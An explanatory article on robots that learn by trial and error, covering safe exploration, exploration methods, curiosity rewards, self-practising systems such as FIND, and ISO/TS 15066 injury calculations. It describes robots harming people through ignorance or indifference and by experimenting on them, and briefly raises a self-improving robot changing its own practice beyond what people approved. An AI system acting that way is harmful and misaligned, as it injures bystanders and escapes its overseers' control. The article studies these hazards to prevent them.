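# Robots that learn by unrestricted trial and error: how they could harm people, and the wider warnings about advanced AI

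## What an unconstrained learning robot is

A learning robot is a physical machine that changes its behaviour based on the results of its own actions. An ordinary factory robot repeats movements that an engineer has written out. For a learning robot, the engineer instead writes a scoring rule and leaves the robot to find movements that score well. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions to learn which ones earn the most reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that this method suits jobs where a good result is easy to recognise but hard to calculate in advance. Their examples include self-driving cars and surgical robots.

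An unconstrained learning robot learns by trial and error with no limit on which actions it may try, what or whom it may try them on, or when it must stop. A program that plays Go can lose a million games without hurting anyone, but a robot's trials are physical, and people may be nearby when they happen. Hardly any real robot is completely unconstrained, but the dangers are easiest to see in that extreme case.

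### Once round the learning loop

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test tasks, gives the example of a factory robot arm that has to learn to assemble widgets by reinforcement learning. At the start, the arm has no information about what works, so it may flail at random and could hit people working nearby.

The arm's cameras and joint sensors produce numbers that describe where the parts lie and how far each joint has bent. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from these observations. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs motor commands. The network's settings are close to arbitrary on the first day, which is why the arm flails.

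After each action comes the reward, a single number. The designer decides what earns it: say one point at the moment a widget is finished and zero at every other moment. Engineers build the learner to make the total as large as possible over time. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, put this a little more formally: a reward function assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, and the learner maximises the accumulated sum. For an attempt that lasts T steps, with reward r₁ at the first step and so on, the simplest version of that sum is

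R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

Finally, the learning algorithm updates the policy to make actions that led to high total reward more likely and other actions less likely. The loop then starts again with the next observation.

An episode is one complete attempt at the task. It might start with loose parts on a tray and end when the widget is finished or a timer runs out. A person or a mechanism then puts the parts back, and the arm tries again. Much of what the arm does in its early episodes is exploration, which means acting in order to learn rather than because the action is already known to be good. The arm can't skip exploration entirely, because it would never find a better movement if it only repeated its best one so far.

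Suppose that in the fortieth episode the arm hits a worker's shoulder. The robot didn't finish a widget, so the reward is zero, the same as for the previous thirty-nine episodes, when the arm swung through empty air. The algorithm therefore treats hitting the worker as no worse than any other movement that failed to produce a widget.

A designer can fix that by subtracting points for hitting someone. The algorithm can learn from this penalty only after a collision has occurred, and probably needs several, since a single sample usually changes a policy only slightly. If the penalty is the robot's only source of information about collisions, someone will be bruised or more seriously injured before it learns to avoid them.

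Resetting the task between episodes also assumes that the effects of each attempt can be undone. Putting the parts back on the tray restores the task but does not heal an injured shoulder. Learning by repeated attempts is poorly suited to irreversible outcomes, which no later action can undo, such as a death or a permanent injury. It works best in what mathematicians call an ergodic environment, where every state can be reached again from every other, and a factory with people in it is not ergodic.

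### What the word "unconstrained" covers

OpenAI pointed out that the arm's case is easy to fix, because the factory can put a barrier around the robot or install a switch that shuts it down whenever a human gets too close. The barrier restricts what the arm can act on, and the switch determines when a trial must end. A cap on speed or force, which most engineers would probably add, restricts the actions themselves. An arm with none of these limits is unconstrained in the sense used here. It can make any movement its motors can produce, on any object or person within reach, for as long as the power stays on.

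OpenAI uses the term more narrowly. Its "unconstrained" agent is a learner that maximises a reward with no limit on cost, a separate number that counts harm or rule-breaking. An arm with no cost limit is therefore unconstrained even inside a locked steel cage, whereas under the broader definition the cage is itself a constraint, and a good one. The broader definition is more useful for asking whether anyone gets hurt, because a worker is equally safe whether the protection is in the algorithm or is a physical barrier.

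OpenAI pointed out that simple physical protections won't always be possible for a system that operates under a wide range of conditions. A home-care robot, for example, can't be fenced off from the people it is meant to help.

Whether a robot is unconstrained also doesn't depend on how capable it is. The flailing arm has almost no skill, and it can still injure someone. Greater skill removes some dangers and adds others, so it helps to separate the ways harm can happen.

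### Three routes to harm

The arm could strike the same worker, with the same force, for quite different reasons.

The arm could make a dangerous movement through ignorance, as when it flails. Nothing in its experience so far marks the movement as dangerous, so the policy is as likely to pick it as any other.

An unconstrained learning robot could experiment on people. After some weeks of training, a robot arm might handle widgets competently while working beside a person who hands it parts. It would predict the widgets' behavior well but the person's poorly. It could learn how she responds to a faster grip or a harder pull by trying them on her, and the uncertainty about her response makes these actions both risky and informative. Some designers also add a curiosity reward for new or informative experience, whatever the task. The robot would then be rewarded for the experiment even if it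 never helped produce a widget.

The arm could also harm someone through indifference, when its predictions are accurate but its goal leaves the person out. Suppose the reward is ten points per widget minus one point for every second spent. Reaching straight across the bench, through the spot where a colleague rests his hand, takes four seconds, and going round takes five. The direct path earns 10 − 4 = 6 points and the detour earns 10 − 5 = 5, so a well-trained policy takes the direct path and hits the hand, because the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

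Ignorance, indifference and experiment can all lead to the same injury, but they need different remedies. Better information cures ignorance, but it prevents harm only if the robot's reward or rules already count injury as bad. If an arm's reward depends only on widgets and seconds, it could still hurt people even with perfect foresight, through indifference rather than ignorance. A robot that experiments to collect information can still learn from an action after being warned that it might hurt someone, so it needs a separate reason to leave people alone.

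These routes to harm can also combine. A robot arm could pull harder on a part partly because the result is uncertain and partly because its reward doesn't account for spraining someone's wrist.

### The safe exploration problem

Researchers had worked on parts of this problem for years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) included it in a short list. The paper, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is about accidents, meaning cases where a designer had one task in mind but the system produced harmful, unexpected results. It acknowledges longer-term worries about superintelligent machines, but argues that one can discuss accidents productively without them and that relying on extreme scenarios tends to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

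"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. In some cases, the designer wrote down the wrong objective. In others, the designer had the right objective, or at least a way of judging results, but checking took too many resources to do often. In the rest, the objective was correct but the learning went wrong because of too little data, badly chosen data, or a model too crude to capture the situation. Safe exploration belongs to this last group, and the paper defines it as the problem of ensuring that exploratory actions don't have negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring.

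"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet is a very bad idea. The designer's objective may be perfectly good here, and a robot with accurate beliefs about electricity would leave the outlet alone. Better beliefs would not stop the same robot from knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way. An objective that covers only cleaning gives no weight to anything else in the room, so the harm persists, in the paper's words, "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

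A workable test is to imagine that the robot could predict every consequence of its actions. If the harm would then disappear, the fault was in the learning; otherwise, it was in the objective. By this test, ignorance is a fault in the learning and indifference is a fault in the objective. Experiment is harder to classify. Amodei and colleagues would presumably treat it as a safe exploration problem, since they define exploration as taking actions that don't look ideal on current information but help the agent learn. A robot with perfect prediction would have nothing to find out and so no motive to experiment. But if the designer has added a curiosity reward, the objective itself rewards the robot for trying things on people.

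The paper also says the problem is worse in robotics than in the settings where reinforcement learning first became known. A bad exploratory move in an Atari game loses some points. In the physical world, it may destroy the robot or leave it in a state it can't get out of, and a robot helicopter may fly into the ground or damage property. Common exploration methods either choose actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, and neither approach has a way to avoid danger. More sophisticated methods, which follow one consistent exploration plan for a long time, could do more damage than random actions.

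In 2016, designers usually dealt with this problem by hard-coding ways to avoid disaster. The helicopter's software, for example, overrides the policy whenever the machine gets too close to the ground, and spins the propellers to gain height. Amodei and colleagues thought this worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them beforehand. They doubted that it would work for a search-and-rescue robot, which could fail in more ways than anyone can list. But they also observed that it often takes very little knowledge to tell which actions are dangerous. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and doesn't need much expertise to see that the book is safer.

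"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists several ways to make exploration safer, including two that the robotics industry has since relied on heavily. One is to start from human demonstrations, so that the robot has less to discover for itself. The other is to explore in a simulator, where a collision injures nobody. According to the paper, some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators can't capture every complex situation.

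### Robots on sale today

Most robots sold today do not explore freely, and many do not learn at all. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, put the number of industrial robots in operation in 2025 at a record 5 million, with more than 600,000 installed that year. It defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator. In a position paper on AI in robotics, the IFR described reinforcement learning as "still emerging in industrial settings", although its use is growing.

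Most robots that learn finish learning before they reach the customer. Kris De Asis of the Openmind Research Institute told reporters for Global Times' *‘Robot kindergarten’ opens in Beijing, exploring self-learning beyond human-led training* (2026) that many robots today learn from human demonstrations, from teleoperation (a person steering the robot remotely) or in simulation, and that what they have learned then stays largely fixed. Four-legged robots are the clearest commercial success. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have all reported using reinforcement learning in their machines' control systems, and Tang and colleagues found that researchers typically trained the early walking policies in simulation and then ran them on the real robot with no further learning. These sources don't count robots by training method, so "most" is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

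Caution is only part of the explanation, because trial and error on real hardware is also slow and breaks things. Tang and colleagues call it "often inefficient and/or unsafe", and De Asis named the lack of robots sturdy enough to withstand their own mistakes as an immediate bottleneck.

In 2019 Ray and colleagues expected a shift towards training robots directly in the real world, because simulators would struggle to reproduce things like human behaviour. The evidence since then is mixed. Learning on physical robots goes back to the 1990s, when the tasks were simple, but according to *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) only a few later projects have used real-world experiments to show that their algorithms work in practice. Some recent research is moving further from physical trials. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action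 Models* (2026) cites several 2025 projects that replace unsafe trials on the robot with a world model, a learned simulator that generates what the robot would have observed after each action. The same paper also presents a method for reinforcement learning on real robotic arms. Other groups let robots practise on real hardware within limits that people help set. The Beijing "kindergarten" is a controlled space, and the self-training arms in The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* start only once safety boundaries are in place.

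The unconstrained robot is a useful limiting case, like a frictionless surface in mechanics. How close a real robot comes to it depends on which limits its makers have kept.

Restricting a robot's learning does not reduce all three risks equally. A robot that stopped learning before it was deployed can't harm anyone by experimenting. It can still do harm through ignorance when it meets something its training didn't cover. Amodei and colleagues warned that strategies a robot learned for cleaning an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. And if the reward used in training didn't account for people, the finished policy won't either, however long the robot trained.

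## How a robot chooses what to try

A learning robot has to explore, but it would get no work done if it did nothing else. Textbooks call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The oldest rules for choosing an action rely on chance. Others reward the robot for learning something new, or have it practise whatever it does badly. The rule matters to people nearby because it largely determines where the arm goes during learning and how often it goes there.

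### Random choice

Engineers use the simplest rule, epsilon-greedy, when the robot has a short menu of actions. The robot keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. At each step it takes

- the action with the highest Q(s, a), with probability 1 − ε;
- an action picked at random from the whole menu, with probability ε.

Suppose the widget arm has ten possible actions, chooses ten times a second and has ε = 0.1. It makes about one random choice every second. If one of the ten actions swings the gripper across the next workplace, the arm will make that swing by chance about once every ten seconds, whether or not someone is sitting there. Engineers commonly lower ε as training goes on (López and Cruz, 2026, *Fade to...Red?*). This makes the random swings rarer, but they stop only when ε reaches zero.

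A motor has no short menu, because it accepts any command within its range. The usual method there is to add a random push to whatever the policy recommends. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

a_t = μ(s_t) + η_t, with η_t ~ N(0, σ²).

Here μ(s_t) is the command the policy would give in situation s_t without any randomness, and η_t is a new random number drawn from a bell curve with spread σ. About 95% of these numbers fall within 2σ of zero. Because a bell curve has no limits, very large values are unlikely but possible unless the engineers cap them.

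Raffin and colleagues tried this on David, a robot with an elastic neck that four tendons pull into position. They limited the commands to keep the force in each tendon between 10 and 40 newtons, but still had to stop the experiment early. The neck received thirty commands a second, each with its own random push, and the resulting jitter was damaging the tendons and would have broken them. They then made the push depend on the robot's posture and changed that dependence only after a set number of steps, so that pushes close together in time were similar. With this smoother noise, they trained the real neck for two hours, after which it followed a test path with average errors below 3 degrees and 3 millimetres.

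Smooth exploration puts less strain on motors, but it also carries the arm further. López and Cruz moved a simulated Fetch arm using only random noise, in runs of 50 steps. Independent pushes tended to cancel out, and the gripper got 24.5 cm from its starting point in an average run. With "red" noise, in which each push resembles the one before, it got 61.4 cm away, and its commands were about nineteen times less jerky. An arm that reached 2.5 times as far in every direction would sweep through roughly sixteen times the volume.

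López and Cruz recommend moving towards red noise as the default for robot learning because it makes motion smoother and learning faster, though the gain in speed depended on the task. On a pick-and-place task, the robot learned more slowly with 15 of the 48 noise settings they tested than with independent noise. The simulation contained no people, but in a typical smooth run the gripper could reach someone half a metre away, which it could not do in a typical jerky run. A setting that protects the hardware could therefore make the area around the robot more dangerous.

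Random movement can also teach a robot about its own body. Roboticists call this motor babbling, by analogy with infants. The robot sends random commands to its joints, records where each limb ends up, and fits a model that predicts the next position from the current position and the command. A simple version is Brownian movement, where each joint angle q changes by a small random amount δ:

q_{t+1} = q_t + δ_t.

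Each random step adds to the last, so a joint's typical distance from its starting position grows with the square root of the number of steps. After a hundred steps of one degree, that distance is about ten degrees, and after ten thousand the joint has probably hit its mechanical stops. Given enough time, a babbling arm reaches nearly everything within its range, and it does so before it has a usable model of its own limbs, let alone of anyone standing next to them.

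Babbling is also inefficient. In *Towards an Extremely Robust Baby Robot With Rich Interaction Ability*, Alhakami, Ashley and colleagues (2024) built a soft-jointed limb covered in cameras and set it to find a printed target. Brownian movement of all four motors took about 16 steps on average to bring the target into view, while a trained policy took about one. They designed the limb from scratch for long, nearly unsupervised trial and error because ordinary robots are "often easily damaged by small random movements". They still built in limits to keep it from overstressing itself, and they intend to relax those limits gradually as the learning algorithms improve.

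### Curiosity as a reward

A robot that moves at random spends much of its time repeating things it already knows. A curiosity reward gives it a reason to go elsewhere. The simplest kind pays for surprise. The robot predicts what its sensors will show after an action, compares the prediction ŝ with what they actually show, s, and earns the squared difference:

r_curiosity = ‖ŝ_{t+1} − s_{t+1}‖².

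The designer adds a bonus for prediction error to the task reward, usually multiplied by a weight. Actions with familiar results then earn almost nothing extra, so the robot moves on to actions whose results it predicts badly.

The weakness of this formula is that it also rewards a robot for studying things it can never learn to predict. A robot that keeps flipping a fair coin will keep guessing wrong about half the time, so it can go on collecting the reward without learning anything.

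Expected information gain avoids this by measuring how much the robot's beliefs would change. Let θ stand for whatever the robot is unsure about, p(θ) for its beliefs before acting, and p(θ | a, o) for its beliefs after taking action a and observing o. The value of trying a is

IG(a) = E_o [ D( p(θ | a, o) ‖ p(θ) ) ],

where E_o means the average over the observations the robot expects, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

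D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(θ) log₂ [ p(θ) / q(θ) ].

Suppose a robot thinks a drawer is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. Pulling the handle would show which is true, raising that possibility's probability from ½ to 1, a gain of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Looking at the lock through a poor camera that gives the right answer 80% of the time would move the probabilities only to 0.8 and 0.2, a gain of 0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.28 bits, so the robot pulls the handle. Once it knows that the drawer is unlocked, the gain from pulling again is zero, as is the gain from flipping a coin that it already knows to be fair.

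Neither formula has a term for damage. If pulling hard might break the drawer, that uncertainty makes the robot more likely to try it. Uncertainty about how a person will react to an action has the same effect.

In a roundup of its robotics research, Facebook AI (2019) described an arm, developed with New York University, that earned extra reward for actions with uncertain outcomes. The researchers measured that uncertainty by the variance of its model's predictions, which is easier to compute than information gain and serves a similar purpose. In some cases the arm learned in tens of attempts instead of hundreds or thousands. Facebook AI was also teaching a six-legged robot to walk with no prior information about its surroundings or its own physical abilities, and hoped to cut the learning time from days or weeks to hours. With researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, it trained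 another robot to predict what its touch sensor would register. That robot explored without any reward, then used its predictions to roll a ball, move a joystick and find a chosen face of a twenty-sided die.

Robots can learn to explore even when nobody designs a reward for it. Princeton Engineering's *Without feedback, AI systems learn to explore* describes experiments by Grace Liu and Ben Eysenbach, who gave simulated robots a single hard goal, such as putting a block in a box, and no feedback along the way. The robots pushed the block about, tested how it moved, and learned the task faster than robots that received guidance. One of them dropped the block and batted it into the box like a table-tennis ball. A real robot that did this would send a block flying, and a designer who had thought only about grasping would probably not have planned for that.

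### Starting from a trained model

Much recent work on real robots begins with a policy that already has some skill. Often this is a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At time t the model takes in an observation o_t, made up of images and joint readings, and an instruction ℓ such as "put the cube in the bowl". Its output is a short run of h commands:

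π(o_t, ℓ) → a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+h−1}.

The robot carries out one run of movements, observes the scene again, and gets the next run from the model. Developers train such models on large collections of robot demonstrations, and some add images and text from the web. A robot that starts with such a model makes early attempts that already roughly resemble the task, with errors such as closing the gripper a centimetre too soon.

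Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, point out that developers typically deploy these models frozen, meaning the network's settings no longer change. If a shifted camera or an unfamiliar mug causes a failure, the robot will probably keep failing the same way until someone collects new demonstrations and retrains it.

A robot whose network is frozen can still learn, however. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) attached a trained memory module to existing models, so that past observations, actions and rewards influence the next action while all network weights stay fixed. Across twelve simulated tasks, their system succeeded 63.4% of the time, against 50.9% for the unmodified model. The gain was smaller on the six tasks that were new to the system, from 53.3% to 60.6%. Frozen weights therefore don't guarantee that a robot's behaviour will stay the same after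 delivery.

Researchers can also keep the trial and error but limit the space where it happens. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues recorded one human demonstration of each task and used its path to guide the robot. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the path, and the nearest point lies ahead of it, a motion planner brings it back to within 5 mm. If the gripper gets stuck near the object, the system backs it out and replays part of the demonstration. After eight minutes of training, a real arm inserted a plug in all 50 attempts. The older method used for comparison never succeeded, despite having twenty demonstrations and the same training time.

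This kind of guide rail is much safer for bystanders than free noise because the arm is unlikely to wander across the room. But it is designed for teaching and is a poor substitute for a barrier, since the demonstrated path avoids the obstacles that were there when it was recorded, not a person who reaches in later. In the experiments with a fixed starting position, the system also switched the corrections off permanently after the first successful attempt that needed fewer than ten of them.

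### FIND and practice aimed at weak skills

Fang and colleagues built a robot system called FIND that roughly follows the advice given to music students to practise the difficult bars instead of playing the easy ones again. Their paper is one of the most detailed recent accounts of a real robot choosing its own practice.

Their robot was a single Franka arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a stand for hanging the mug. The researchers wrote a list of eight tasks in four reversible pairs: put a cube in the bowl and take it out, stack the cubes and unstack them, open the drawer and close it, hang the mug and take it down. The pairing removed most of the need to reset the table between attempts, because another attempt could start from wherever the last one left the objects.

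Before each attempt, a commercial vision-language model looks at the table and works out which tasks are possible. The robot can't take the mug down, for example, if it isn't hanging up. FIND keeps the last twenty results for each task i and computes the recent success rate p_i, starting from test runs of the original model. Each task then gets a weight

w_i = max(ε, 1 − p_i),

where ε is now a small minimum weight and has nothing to do with the ε of random choice. The probability of practising task i is its weight divided by the total weight of all the tasks that are currently possible. Impossible tasks get probability zero.

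As a made-up example, suppose three tasks are possible and the robot has recently succeeded at them 90%, 50% and 30% of the time. Their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, which add up to 1.3. The robot therefore practises the easiest task about 8% of the time, the middle one 38% and the hardest 54%. The minimum weight ensures that the robot occasionally practises even a task with a perfect record, so that FIND can detect any decline.

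The vision-language model compares a photograph taken before the attempt with one taken after, and marks the attempt a success or a failure. That mark serves as the reward and updates the success rate. Fang and colleagues checked the model they used on a hundred photograph pairs, and its marks matched the human labels every time. When the model judged which tasks were possible, it was correct 96% of the time.

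The robot began with fifty demonstrations of each of eight tabletop tasks. In one representative run, it completed 456 attempts in six hours. People had to rearrange the scene 30 times, on average once every twelve minutes, and the longest stretch without help lasted 48 minutes. In 21 of those cases the robot had dropped something in an awkward position, in seven the objects were hard to separate, and in two something had ended up out of reach. Over five independent runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, with humans judging the test attempts.

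The weighting seems to have mattered. When Fang and colleagues removed it, the robot improved much more slowly.

### What FIND may not try

FIND's practice involves very little free exploration, and the limits come from three parts of the design.

The vision-language model can only pick out possible tasks from the researchers' fixed list of eight. A robot that could invent its own tasks might have decided to practise throwing the mug.

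FIND also freezes the original vision-language-action model, π₀.₅, after it has been fine-tuned on the demonstrations. A much smaller network learns corrections on top of it. These corrections start at zero, so on the first attempt the robot behaves exactly as it did before.

Finally, the corrections themselves are bounded. The command that reaches the arm is

a = clip(a_base + αΔa),

where a_base comes from the frozen model, Δa is the learned correction, α caps its size, and "clip" cuts off anything outside the permitted range. Before using a correction, FIND also estimates how much reward the corrected and uncorrected commands would bring, and falls back on the uncorrected one unless the correction looks clearly better. This resembles a safety filter but does a different job, because it compares predicted success and ignores danger. If the corrected movement were more likely to hang the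 mug and also more likely to hit someone's wrist, it would pass.

The weighting counts harmless and harmful failures alike, as the widget arm's reward did. If researchers added "hand the cup to the person" to the list and the robot managed it one time in five, the task would get a weight of 0.8, and the robot would practise handing cups to that person more than almost any other task. This did not arise in Fang and colleagues' experiment, because all eight tasks involved only objects. Their operating statistics count the times people had to step in to fix the scene, so they are evidence about the robot's autonomy but give little evidence of how safe it would be to sit at the table.

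### Levels of self-improvement

FIND gets better at its tasks but not at practising. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases its survey of self-improving robots on this distinction. It separates what a robot uses to do a task, such as its policy and stored skills, from the procedure that improves them, such as the training method, the choice of practice and the test for accepting a change. The survey uses a six-level scale.

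| Level | What the robot changes by itself | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or only changes that depend on people correcting or labelling its attempts | Not applicable |
| L1 | Its ability to do the task | The same task |
| L2 | Its ability and its way of improving | The same task |
| L3 | Its ability | Across different tasks |
| L4 | Its ability and its way of improving | Across different tasks |
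| L5 | As L4, with independent proof that each new way of improving works better than the last | Across different tasks |

Two tasks count as different only if they need a different sequence of skills. Picking up a cup from a table and picking one up from the top of a cabinet are therefore the same task. Getting the cup out of a closed cabinet is a different task because the robot has to open the door first.

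Level L5 requires a controlled comparison between two copies of the same robot, which start with the same experience and are allowed the same number of trials. One copy uses the old improvement procedure, the other uses the new one, and an outside evaluator scores both. The copy using the new procedure must score higher, and this must hold for each successive revision.

A few robot systems revise how they learn, for instance by rewriting their training code after robot trials. But Zhou and colleagues conclude that nothing in the literature they surveyed has shown that such revisions make later learning more effective, round after round and across tasks.

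By these definitions, FIND appears to rank near the bottom. Its success rates change as it practises, but the weighting formula, the size limit on corrections and the training recipe stayed as the researchers wrote them, and the researchers tested it on the same eight tasks it had practised. That suggests L1, or L0 if the thirty rescues count as human intervention in the learning.

The levels don't measure danger, since even the flailing arm at L0 can injure someone. But if a robot could revise its own choice of practice, people might approve one set of trials and then discover it running another, a problem FIND doesn't have. Zhou and colleagues therefore want the safety rules and the outside evaluator kept where the improvement procedure can't alter them.

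### Robots in homes and factories in late 2026

Like the four-legged robots already on sale, the humanoids that have recently gone into homes and factories mostly did their trial and error elsewhere. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is the company's account of how its humanoid learned to walk. Thousands of simulated copies, each with slightly different physical properties, tripped, slipped and were shoved. The engineers then moved the finished policy to the real robot without further tuning.

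In September 2026 Figure published results from trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure itself reported that the robots completed 56% of the trials and that it had not trained or fine-tuned them in those homes. The same article describes a ten-month pilot in 2025 at BMW's South Carolina plant, where a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts for welding and BMW added safety barriers and partitions. 1X offers remote supervision by a human expert when its home robot NEO faces an unfamiliar task, which is close to the opposite of letting the robot experiment.

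Research systems show a similar pattern. Menow's *Apple met un Mac mini dans un robot* reports on HALO, a humanoid system from Apple researchers that learned from about 300 hours of data generated in 1,000 simulated homes. In 360 real trials of single tasks, such as sitting on a chair or crawling under a table, it succeeded 91% of the time. When it had to chain several actions, its average success rate fell to 70%. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford and Caltech project in which a humanoid tidied a kitchen it had never seen. A general-purpose AI model directed the robot by calling on a library of ready-made movement skills. The robot remembered where things were and changed its plan when an action failed, but its skills did not change.

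Learning on physical robots is nevertheless growing. Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026) describes a method that let 96 real robots learn from one another's successes instead of mainly from human demonstrations. That account is an AI-written summary of a single news report, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the project's existence. If it is right, the robots' sharing of successes again reduces the role of chance in what they try.

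Many robots learn by random trial in simulation, but that is a poor description of what the robots above did around people. On real hardware, randomness mainly takes the form of small variations on a policy that already partly works and weighted random choices from an approved list of tasks. It is less certain how long robots will be limited to such a list. Fang and colleagues say a next step is robots that discover new things to practise for themselves, and a robot that could do that in a kitchen would be much closer to unrestricted trial and error than anything Figure or Apple has shown.

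## How a robot's movements injure people

A robot's movement affects a bystander's body in the same way whether the command behind it came from random noise, a practised skill or a person with a remote control. The command makes the motors turn the joints, and each joint swings everything attached beyond it. A shoulder joint that turns at one radian (about 57 degrees) per second moves a gripper 0.8 metres away at 0.8 metres per second. If the elbow turns the same way at the same time, its motion adds to that speed, so several modest motor commands can together move the gripper fast. The injury also depends on where the gripper hits the person, what is behind them and what the robot is holding.

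### From movement to injury

An impact is a brief knock, after which the person or the arm moves away. Crushing happens when a wall, a bench or another part of the robot leaves the person no room to move and the motors keep pushing. Crushing was the more common of the two in the 369 accidents that Lee, Shin and Lim (2021) collected for *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, all of which involved robots injuring workers in Korea between 2009 and 2019. The machine trapped or crushed part of the worker's body in 191 of them (52%), and another 134 (36%) were collisions. The injuries were to the hands and fingers in 31% of the cases and to the head and face in 24%.

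Legged robots can also fall on people. If a 40 kg humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops half a metre, gravity supplies 40 × 9.8 × 0.5 = 196 joules, whatever the motors are doing. Much of that energy goes into the floor, but the published limits for contact with the chest, worked out below, correspond to only about 0.4 to 1.6 joules.

A robot can injure someone without touching them, by dropping or throwing an object. A half-kilogram mug that slips from a gripper one metre above a person's foot lands with about 5 joules of energy. Twelve of the Korean accidents involved flying objects, such as tools or robot parts that had come loose. A learning robot might also throw things because throwing earns reward, like the simulated robot that batted a block into its box.

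The object in a robot's gripper can affect the risk of injury more than the force of the robot's movement. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, compare a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy. The needle concentrates the energy on a tiny area and causes sharp pain, while the ball spreads it out and may cause none. A knife can turn a harmless bump into a wound for the same reason. Force hardly matters with a cup of hot coffee, because a gentle tilt is enough to scald someone.

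### Two masses and a spring

Engineers calculate safe speeds for impacts and crushing with a simple model from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. The specification sets rules for collaborative robots, or cobots, which are industrial arms meant to work next to people without a fence. Zanella and colleagues reconstruct the model's derivation step by step.

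The model treats a collision as two blocks with a spring between them. One block has mass m_R, the share of the robot's mass that takes part in the collision. The other has mass m_H, the equivalent share of the person's body. The spring represents the flesh, and its stiffness k is the force needed per metre of compression. The body part is at rest when the robot hits it at speed v.

As the flesh compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at a common speed u. Total momentum stays the same, so

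m_R v = (m_R + m_H) u.

At that moment the flesh is at its most compressed. The kinetic energy that has disappeared from the motion is now stored in the flesh:

½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) u² = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

The reduced mass, μ, is smaller than either of the two masses, and close to the lighter one when they differ greatly. When a heavy arm hits a hand that is free to move, it mostly pushes the hand aside, so only a small part of the arm's energy compresses flesh.

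A spring that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/2k. If F is the largest force the body part may receive, then ½μv² must not exceed F²/2k. Solving for v gives the maximum safe speed:

v = F / √(μk).

Here v is the robot's speed relative to the person, so someone who runs into a motionless arm can exceed the limit. Zanella and colleagues use a similar case to argue that safety can't be a property of the robot alone.

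### A worked example

Suppose the widget arm's moving parts weigh 16 kg and it is carrying a 2 kg part. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its load, which gives 16/2 + 2 = 10 kg. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's figures for the human body. For the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons, the stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre (25,000 newtons per metre), and the effective mass is 40 kg. Therefore

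μ = (10 × 40) / (10 + 40) = 8 kg,

v = 140 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.31 metres per second.

The energy stored in the chest at that speed is 140²/(2 × 25,000) ≈ 0.39 joules.

The 140-newton limit applies to sustained contact. For contact lasting less than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force, because tissue tolerates short loads better. Doubling the force doubles the permitted speed, so the limit for a quick knock on the chest is about 0.63 metres per second.

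The limit must be stricter when a body part is trapped. If the worker's back is against a wall, her chest can't move away, so Zanella and colleagues treat m_H as infinite. The reduced mass then equals the robot's effective mass, 10 kg. The table shows the results of both versions of the formula for the same arm, using the force limits for sustained contact.

| Body part | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Maximum speed, free to move (m/s) | Maximum speed, trapped (m/s) |
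|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 35 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 40 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Trapping makes little difference to the speed limit for the chest, which is already heavy compared with the robot's arm, but it cuts the limit for a hand to about a quarter. A robot arm moving at a safe speed for open space can therefore be far too fast over a bench, where it could trap a hand against the hard surface. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for sustained contact but does not change the masses when someone is trapped, and they recommend using the stricter formula.

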